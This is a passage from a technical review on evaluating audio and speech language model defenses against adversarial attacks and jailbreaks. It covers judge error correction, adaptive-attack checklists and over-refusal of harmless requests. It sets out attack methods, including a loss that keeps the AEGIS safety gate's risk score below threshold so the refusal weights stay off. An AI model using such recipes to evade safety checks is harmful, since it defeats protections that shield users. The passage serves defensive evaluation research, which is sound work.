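The judge flagged 28.8% of the larger adversarially trained model's answers, but it catches only 65% of unsafe answers. If it had no false alarms, the true unsafe rate would be 0.288/0.65, or about 44%. Alexos and colleagues don't report the false alarm rate. If it were 5%, the corrected unsafe rate would be 40%, and if it were 10%, 34%. At about 14%, false alarms would offset the missed unsafe answers, and the true rate would match the original 28.8%.

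The 65% is uncertain too. Suppose people had marked 40 of the 100 answers unsafe, and the judge had caught 26 of them with no false alarms. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for the true unsafe rate would then run from about 29% to 68%.

The correction also assumes that the judge scored one answer per recording. If the attack stopped at the first answer flagged as unsafe, as in SpeechGuard, the judge may have scored up to 50, with more chances both to catch an unsafe answer and to flag a safe one by mistake.

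Alexos and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the same judge, with the same instructions, scored every model, but their results cast doubt on this. The judge flagged 87.9% of the larger base model's answers. If it had caught only 65% of that model's unsafe answers, the true unsafe rate would be 135%, which is impossible. It must have caught nearly all of them, so it cannot have caught 65% for every model.

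A judge could easily do worse on models trained to refuse. Peri and colleagues found answers that began with a refusal and then gave harmful information, which a judge may mistake for refusals. The table shows what different catch rates would mean for the larger models, assuming no false alarms.

| Catch rate, safety tuning | Catch rate, adversarial training | Unsafe, safety tuning | Unsafe, adversarial training |
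|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 79% | 44% |
| 95% | 65% | 54% | 44% |
| 95% | 50% | 54% | 58% |

In the last row, adversarial training has made the model less safe. This case is extreme, but such reversals do happen. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used one judge to score two language models' answers to biology questions. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judge's accuracy was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Fiedler also found a case where applying the same correction to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

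The main comparison involves only 132 answers, hardly more than the 100 that people labeled to check the judge, so people could have labeled all 132.

### Refusing harmless questions

A model that refuses everything has a safety rate of 100%. Alexos and colleagues mixed in harmless questions to keep the model helpful, but they don't report how often it answered harmless questions properly after adversarial training. The relevance figures don't measure this, because they come from harmful questions, where a refusal can count as relevant. On those questions, 71.2% of answers were safe and 86% were relevant, so between 57% and 71% were both.

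Making a model safer can also make it refuse many more harmless requests. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* reports that a defensive prompt, an added instruction to behave safely, cut the average attack success rate across ten models from 24.5% to 6.4% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%. The attacks reworded or re-voiced requests and used no gradients, so the success rates are weak evidence about adversarial training. Running the same 100 harmless requests through the adversarially trained models would show whether they also refuse too many.

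### A 2026 test on a full-duplex agent

Nobody appears to have published an independent re-test of these models. The same survey describes their training but tests other defenses. To re-test them, an outsider would probably have to train a new copy, because the paper doesn't link to any code or weights.

The closest new evidence comes from Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*. They adversarially trained a 7-billion-parameter voice agent that listens and speaks at the same time, as a comparison for their own defense, PALS. PALS adds noise only during training and shapes it using a model of hearing and the agent's audio codec.

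Their attack did have a projection, which kept every frequency component of the perturbation at or below the level that the surrounding speech should mask. It took 1,000 steps from each of five starting points. The attacker tried to force a chosen reply, silence the agent, or get an unsafe answer. The table gives the attack success rates and the WER on clean speech.

| System | Chosen reply | Silence | Unsafe answer | Clean WER |
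|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary noise in training | 41.5% | 39.8% | 33.0% | 8.3% |
| Adversarial training | 19.4% | 17.2% | 15.8% | 8.9% |
| PALS | 8.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 7.7% |

This is stronger evidence that adversarial training can help a speech language model. The test for unsafe answers used 520 requests, so its margin of error is about 3 points. Software measured whether the agent was speaking, so the result for silence doesn't depend on a judge. Adversarial training also did much better than ordinary noise, the kind of control the 2025 study lacked.

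The 15.8% can't be compared with the 28.8% of unsafe answers from the larger FLAN-T5 model. To get unsafe answers, Shamsaie and Modarressi optimized one three-second clip for a category of requests and played it before each request. Finding a clip that works on many requests is harder than perturbing each recording separately, so an attack on individual requests might succeed more often.

The attack may also have had poor gradients, because the agent turns speech into codec tokens and the attack used a straight-through estimator for the choice of codeword. Prescott and colleagues' soft choice would be a natural alternative. Shamsaie and Modarressi don't report whether success leveled off before 1,000 steps, so running the attack for longer on the adversarially trained agent would be a sensible start.

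## What an audio robustness report should contain

Papers on adversarial robustness often have gaps like the missing convergence check in Shamsaie and Modarressi's test. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist to help researchers avoid them. The checklist draws mostly on image classifiers, but nearly all of it applies to speech.

### The 2019 checklist

The checklist starts with flaws that can invalidate a whole claim. To avoid them, a paper should state its threat model, attack the full defense with a loss that suits it, and report accuracy on clean inputs. It should list every attack setting and plot the success rate against the perturbation budget, up to a budget where the attack always succeeds. If the defense rejects suspicious inputs, the paper should also report how many clean inputs it rejects at each threshold.

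Other items test the attack itself, and most take little work. Evaluators should check convergence and start the attack from several random points; prior work found ten effective. They should also try a new attack on a model known to be weak, since an attack that fails there is probably built wrongly. Success against a weak model does not prove much, however. Prescott and colleagues' adaptive attack broke MP3 compression in front of Whisper but almost completely failed against neural codecs.

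Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, yet many of the audio tests stopped at 50 or 100. They also warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it, because training may have tuned the model to that attack in particular. Alexos and colleagues tested their refusal-trained models only with the training attack.

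Publishing code and trained models matters because it lets outside researchers test a defense without first rebuilding it. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined the defenses from ICLR 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated older defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Outside tests of audio defenses seem to be at least as rare.

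The checklist is a poor way to score defenses, as its designers acknowledge. A useless defense could meet all the items, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not satisfy every item even though it was one of the strongest defenses known at the time.

### Adaptive attacks that were too weak

Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They still broke all thirteen defenses they chose, using only known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own. Designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without working out what the new defense required.

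One of the thirteen was an ensemble, a group of image classifiers that decide together. Its designers reported 48% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Designers' version, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
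| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0% |

These changes required no insight into the defense. Similar tuning lowered the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' best speaker recognizer by 25 points.

Another of the thirteen was a detector for speech recognition. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. This assumes that a perturbation computed for the whole recording will stop working when the recording is cut. The detector's designers tried three adaptive attacks, which sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation's loudness. Tramèr and colleagues took this as proof of a mistake somewhere.

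Their own attack minimized

$$L(f(x'),\, t) + L(f(x'_{\text{pre}}),\, t_{\text{pre}})$$

where $x'$ is the attacked recording, $x'_{\text{pre}}$ its first part, $t$ the attacker's sentence and $t_{\text{pre}}$ the beginning of that sentence. If the target is "open the front door", the first half of the recording might have to produce "open the". The choice of $t_{\text{pre}}$ is easy to get wrong. A tester might push the first part toward the beginning of the model's current transcript, which is what the detector compares it with. But that transcript is still wrong early in the attack, so the two losses would pull in different directions.

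The hardest version of the detector cuts the recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of its length. Tramèr and colleagues optimized for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% together and found that the attack also worked for cuts in between. It fooled the recognizer and the detector every time. The median perturbation grew from 41 to 46 in 16-bit units, an increase of 1 dB.

The defense's designers had already tried nearly the same attack. Tramèr and colleagues suspected an error in the designers' implementation, but could not check because the attack code had not been released. Audio papers should therefore include code for their attacks as well as their defenses.

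### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that researchers working on language models had not applied much of this experience. The twelve defenses Nasr's team tested were meant to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Some added their own instructions, some trained the model on attacks, some filtered its inputs or outputs, and some relied on a check hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses.

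The original tests mainly used fixed collections of old attacks, or general-purpose automated attacks with little computing time. Stronger automated attacks are not sufficient either. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues also checked every success by hand, because an attack optimized against an automatic judge can fool the judge instead of the model.

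These experiments used text, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed against audio defenses. But they make a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of recordings much less impressive.

### What audio adds

**Gradients and features.** An audio paper should say how far back the gradient travels and which steps it replaces with a stand-in. Hugging Face's Whisper feature extractor, for example, cuts the gradient off before it reaches the waveform. A quick check is to change one audio sample by a tiny amount $h$ in each direction and compare the effect on the loss with the calculated gradient $g_i$:

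$$\frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h} \approx g_i$$

Here $e_i$ is a signal with a 1 at sample $i$ and zeros elsewhere. If every step is differentiable, the two sides should agree for most samples. For a quantizer, the left side is usually zero, so the tester should use BPDA.

Papers should report the loudness of a perturbation as both the largest change per sample and the SNR, because a perturbation with $\epsilon = 0.002$ can be faint under loud speech and obvious under quiet speech. Quality scores are a useful addition to these measurements but a poor replacement for them. In their Whisper study, Liao and colleagues required each attack to score at least 2.5 on three automatic measures on which clean speech scored 3.07, 3.71 and 3.76. That rule can't be converted into decibels, and it allows a noticeable loss of quality. Prescott and colleagues report quality alongside $\epsilon$, which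 is more informative. At $\epsilon = 0.02$, the PESQ quality score fell from 4.64 to 1.59 under attack and to 1.63 with random noise, so perturbations at the larger budgets in that study were clearly audible.

A report should also print its SNR formula. Olivier and Raj's 2022 comparison gives it as the logarithm of 20 times the amplitude ratio, when it should be 20 times the logarithm of the ratio. For a ratio of 10, the printed version gives 2.3 instead of 20 dB. Their formula for setting the budget is correct, so this is probably a misprint, but someone who copied it would get meaningless numbers.

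**Changes outside the waveform budget.** A developer deploying a model needs to know how it handles changes that no $\epsilon$ covers, such as the Kenansville attack that defeated AudioNet. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists failure to carry over between threat models as one of the main limits of adversarial training, along with cost for large models and loss of clean accuracy. Papers should report results for changes outside the budget separately from results for those within it.

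If a defense uses randomness, testers should increase the number of random draws per attack step until the result stops changing, as Chen and colleagues did for FeCo.

**Votes and detectors.** The attack has to account for whatever turns the model's outputs into a decision, as the attack on WaveGuard did by controlling both transcripts. Sometimes a simple substitute for a vote is enough. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a vote among three image classifiers by averaging their probabilities, which reduced accuracy to 1.5%. Accuracy was 13.5% in the original test, which used more than three times the budget.

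**Uncertainty.** The Wilson interval works for a share of safe answers but not for WER, which can exceed 100%. Prescott and colleagues used the bootstrap instead. They drew 500 recordings at random from the 500 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculated the WER. They repeated this many times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Under their BPDA attack at $\epsilon = 0.01$, Whisper's WER was 104.69% ± 17.20 with MP3 and 11.15% ± 1.33 with EnCodec. The wide interval for MP3 probably comes from a few recordings with very long, repetitive transcripts.

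Intervals like the narrow one for EnCodec show only how much the result would change with other recordings and the same attack. The attack on EnCodec was poor, so the true worst-case WER could be far above the interval.

Papers that use a language model as a judge to label answers as safe or unsafe should report how many unsafe answers the judge misses and how many safe ones it flags, separately for each defense. The judge used on the refusal-trained models missed about a third of their unsafe answers.

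**The worst result for each recording.** Suppose one attack fools a speaker recognizer on recordings 1 and 2 out of four, and another fools it on recording 3. The success rates are 50% and 25%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 75%. If $s_a(x_k)$ is 1 when attack $a$ works on recording $x_k$ and 0 otherwise, the figure to report is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max_a s_a(x_k) \quad\text{and not}\quad \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_a(x_k)$$

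For word error rate (WER), a tester can keep the transcript with the most errors for each recording. If the defense is randomized, the worst of many noisy results may be due to chance, so the final score should come from new random draws.

### What the audio papers report

The table compares fifteen evaluations on three of these points. "Not needed" means that the defended system adds no randomness when it runs.

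| Work | What the attack was computed on | Measure of loudness | Averaging over random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WaveGuard* | Recognizer and detector, targeted attack only | Peak, also relative to speech | Noise known in advance |
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Recognizer and filter | Segmental SNR | Not needed |
| Olivier and Raj, voting defense | Noisy recognizer without the vote | SNR | 16 draws |
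| Chen and colleagues | Complete system | $\epsilon$ and SNR | Up to 300 draws, settled at about 275 |
| Wu and colleagues | Complete system | $\epsilon$ or total energy | More draws made little difference |
| Peri and colleagues | Complete system, one model of four | SNR | None described |
| Pizzi and colleagues | Each trained model | Peak relative to speech | Not needed |
| Djanibekov and colleagues | Undefended model | $\epsilon$ | Not needed |
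| Alexos and colleagues | Each trained model | SNR, with no fixed limit | Not needed |
| Liao and colleagues | Undefended Whisper-small | $\epsilon$ or feature budget, quality scores | None through the defenses |
| Nafez and colleagues | Each trained model | $\epsilon$ set from an SNR of 27 dB | Not needed |
| Prescott and colleagues | Recognizer and codec | $\epsilon$, quality scores | Up to 8 draws of the attack's own noise |
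| Bai and colleagues | Complete system, except for codecs | $\epsilon$ | None described |
| Shamsaie and Modarressi | Each trained agent | Model of hearing | Not needed |
| *AEGIS* | Nothing, as the recordings were fixed | None | Not applicable |

Twelve of the fifteen studies computed an attack on at least part of the defended system, so most audio researchers have learned the basic lesson of adaptive testing, but the details of their tests are weaker. Six studies tested defenses that draw new random numbers for each recording, and only two of them, by Chen and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, checked whether their attacks had used enough draws. The studies also measure loudness in such different ways that readers can't rank the defenses by how loud an attack has to be to succeed.

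### Shared software and a shared comparison

Using the same software would remove some of this variety. Olivier and Raj released their software, robust_speech, with the 2022 comparison. It builds on SpeechBrain, a toolkit for training speech models, and includes PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, a genetic attack and Kenansville. For targeted attacks, they kept three possible sentences and used the one closest in length to what the speaker had said. Otherwise, an attack could look weak because it had to fit a long sentence into a short recording. They ran the slowest attacks on only 100 recordings.

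A shared tool also comes with default settings, which Pizzi and colleagues used without tuning them to each model. The software is a good starting point, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate fitting the attack to the defense.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, from May 2026, has the broadest common test for speech language models. It tests ten open models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, using five attacks. Three attacks reword a request before a synthetic voice reads it. The other two produce 20 versions of the recording by changing the voice or processing the sound, and succeed if any version gets an unsafe answer. The table shows averages over the five attacks.

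| Defense | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield, a filter on the input | 19.0% | 30.7% |
| Prompt telling the model to behave safely | 7.7% | 46.1% |

(The paper's own attack averages, such as 24.5% with no defense, are lower because they include requests with no attack.)

An audio robustness report should include more than one attack, because a filter can look nearly perfect against one and barely affect another. VoiceShield reduced the success rate of ordinary jailbreak prompts read aloud from 17.6% to 0.4%, but it reduced the success rate of the attack using 20 different voices only from 45.8% to 44.1%.

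The comparison also reports that trying 20 voices took 75 seconds per request, whereas putting the request inside a fictional story took 12 seconds and worked 37.6% of the time. These figures help a company estimate what casual misuse would look like, but they are of little use for judging security against a determined attacker, who can easily spend 75 seconds on a request.

Four people checked samples of the automatic judge's labels. The paper reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

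$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judge and people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.858 for unsafe answers and 0.813 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the judge and people each called 10% of answers unsafe, chance agreement would be 82%, and a kappa of 0.858 would mean they agreed on about 97% of answers.

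A judge that is accurate enough for single answers may be less reliable for attacks with 20 attempts. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers as unsafe, and its mistakes were independent, it would record a false success for 18% of the requests that the model answered safely all 20 times. Having people check one flagged answer per request would remove most of this error.

The comparison leaves out white-box adaptive attacks, as the paper acknowledges. Its search over 20 voices keeps whatever works on the defended system but doesn't use the defense to choose what to try next.

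### A 2026 defense tested on fixed recordings

*AEGIS*, published in September 2026, has the same limitation. Liao, Chiu and colleagues found that a speech language model's middle layers often contain a usable signal that a request is harmful, even when the model goes on to answer it. In their defense, a small network called the gate reads that signal and outputs a risk score $g$ between 0 and 1. If $g$ is above a threshold, extra trained weights in the later layers push the model toward refusing.

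Across six models and three collections of jailbreak recordings, the defense reduced unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% on average. When the researchers left the test collection out of training, a sensible way to test whether the defense generalizes, unsafe answers averaged 2.6%. But on one collection left out of training, Voxtral Small still gave unsafe answers 13.2% of the time, compared with 22.8% without the defense. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 6.3 percentage points on average, which the researchers call marginal, but for Voxtral Small they more than tripled, from 3.2% to 10.9%.

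The recordings did not change in response to the defense, but its design suggests an obvious adaptive attack. If an attacker keeps the risk score below the threshold $\theta$, the extra weights stay off and only the original model is left to fool. A tester could minimize

$$L(f(x+\delta),\, y) + c\,\max(0,\; g(x+\delta) - \theta)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $y$ the answer the attacker wants, and $c$ sets how much the gate matters. The gate is an ordinary network with usable gradients, and the code is public. PGD already gets unsafe answers from undefended Qwen2-Audio most of the time, so what remains to learn is how much harder the gate makes it.

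Nafez and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and Shamsaie and Modarressi, who wrote the other 2026 defense papers in the table, all attacked defended models directly. They study defenses against computed perturbations, where PGD is the usual test. AEGIS is meant to stop many kinds of jailbreak, including reworded and multilingual requests. Researchers in that area more often share collections of recordings.

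### The cost, and a smaller test

Researchers can reasonably object that all this takes a lot of computation and work. The tuned attack on FeCo took 27,500 gradient computations per recording. Prescott and colleagues halved the number of recordings for their adaptive attacks and skipped the smallest budgets for one of them because of the computation required. Designing an attack for each defense also takes time and skill, and a small laboratory may have neither the time nor the graphics cards.

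This is a reason to test fewer recordings rather than use a weaker attack. With 100 recordings, the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is about 10 points either way. The weak first attack on FeCo was run on 2,887 recordings and overstated FeCo's accuracy by about 25 points, an error that more recordings would not have reduced. A strong attack on 100 recordings would have come closer to the true accuracy.

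For an adversarially trained model with no randomness, a minimal test could use 100 recordings and the model's own weights:

1. Check the gradient numerically on a few samples.
2. Run PGD for 1,000 steps from five random starting points, at the budget the paper claims.
3. On 20 of the recordings, double the steps, try two other step sizes, and raise the budget until the attack always works.
4. Repeat with a different loss, and add perturbations transferred from the undefended model.
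5. Keep the worst result for each recording, and give an interval, the clean result, $\epsilon$ and the SNR.

The second item, the PGD runs, is the largest, at 500,000 gradient computations. Liao and colleagues' feature attack on Whisper-small took about 0.2 seconds per step, including its vocoder. At that speed, the PGD runs would take about 28 hours on one graphics card, or less if the card processed several recordings at once.

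Evaluating a randomized defense also requires finding the right number of draws, and 20 recordings are enough to start that search. A full attack on 100 recordings, with 275 draws at each of 100 steps, would then take 2.75 million computations, or under eight hours at 10 milliseconds each. For a speech language model, people can label the 100 final answers by hand in an afternoon.

A small test can show that a defense fails, but not that it is strong. Its designers should say so, and publish the trained model, the attack code and the attacked recordings so that someone with more computing time could continue from the best perturbations already found.
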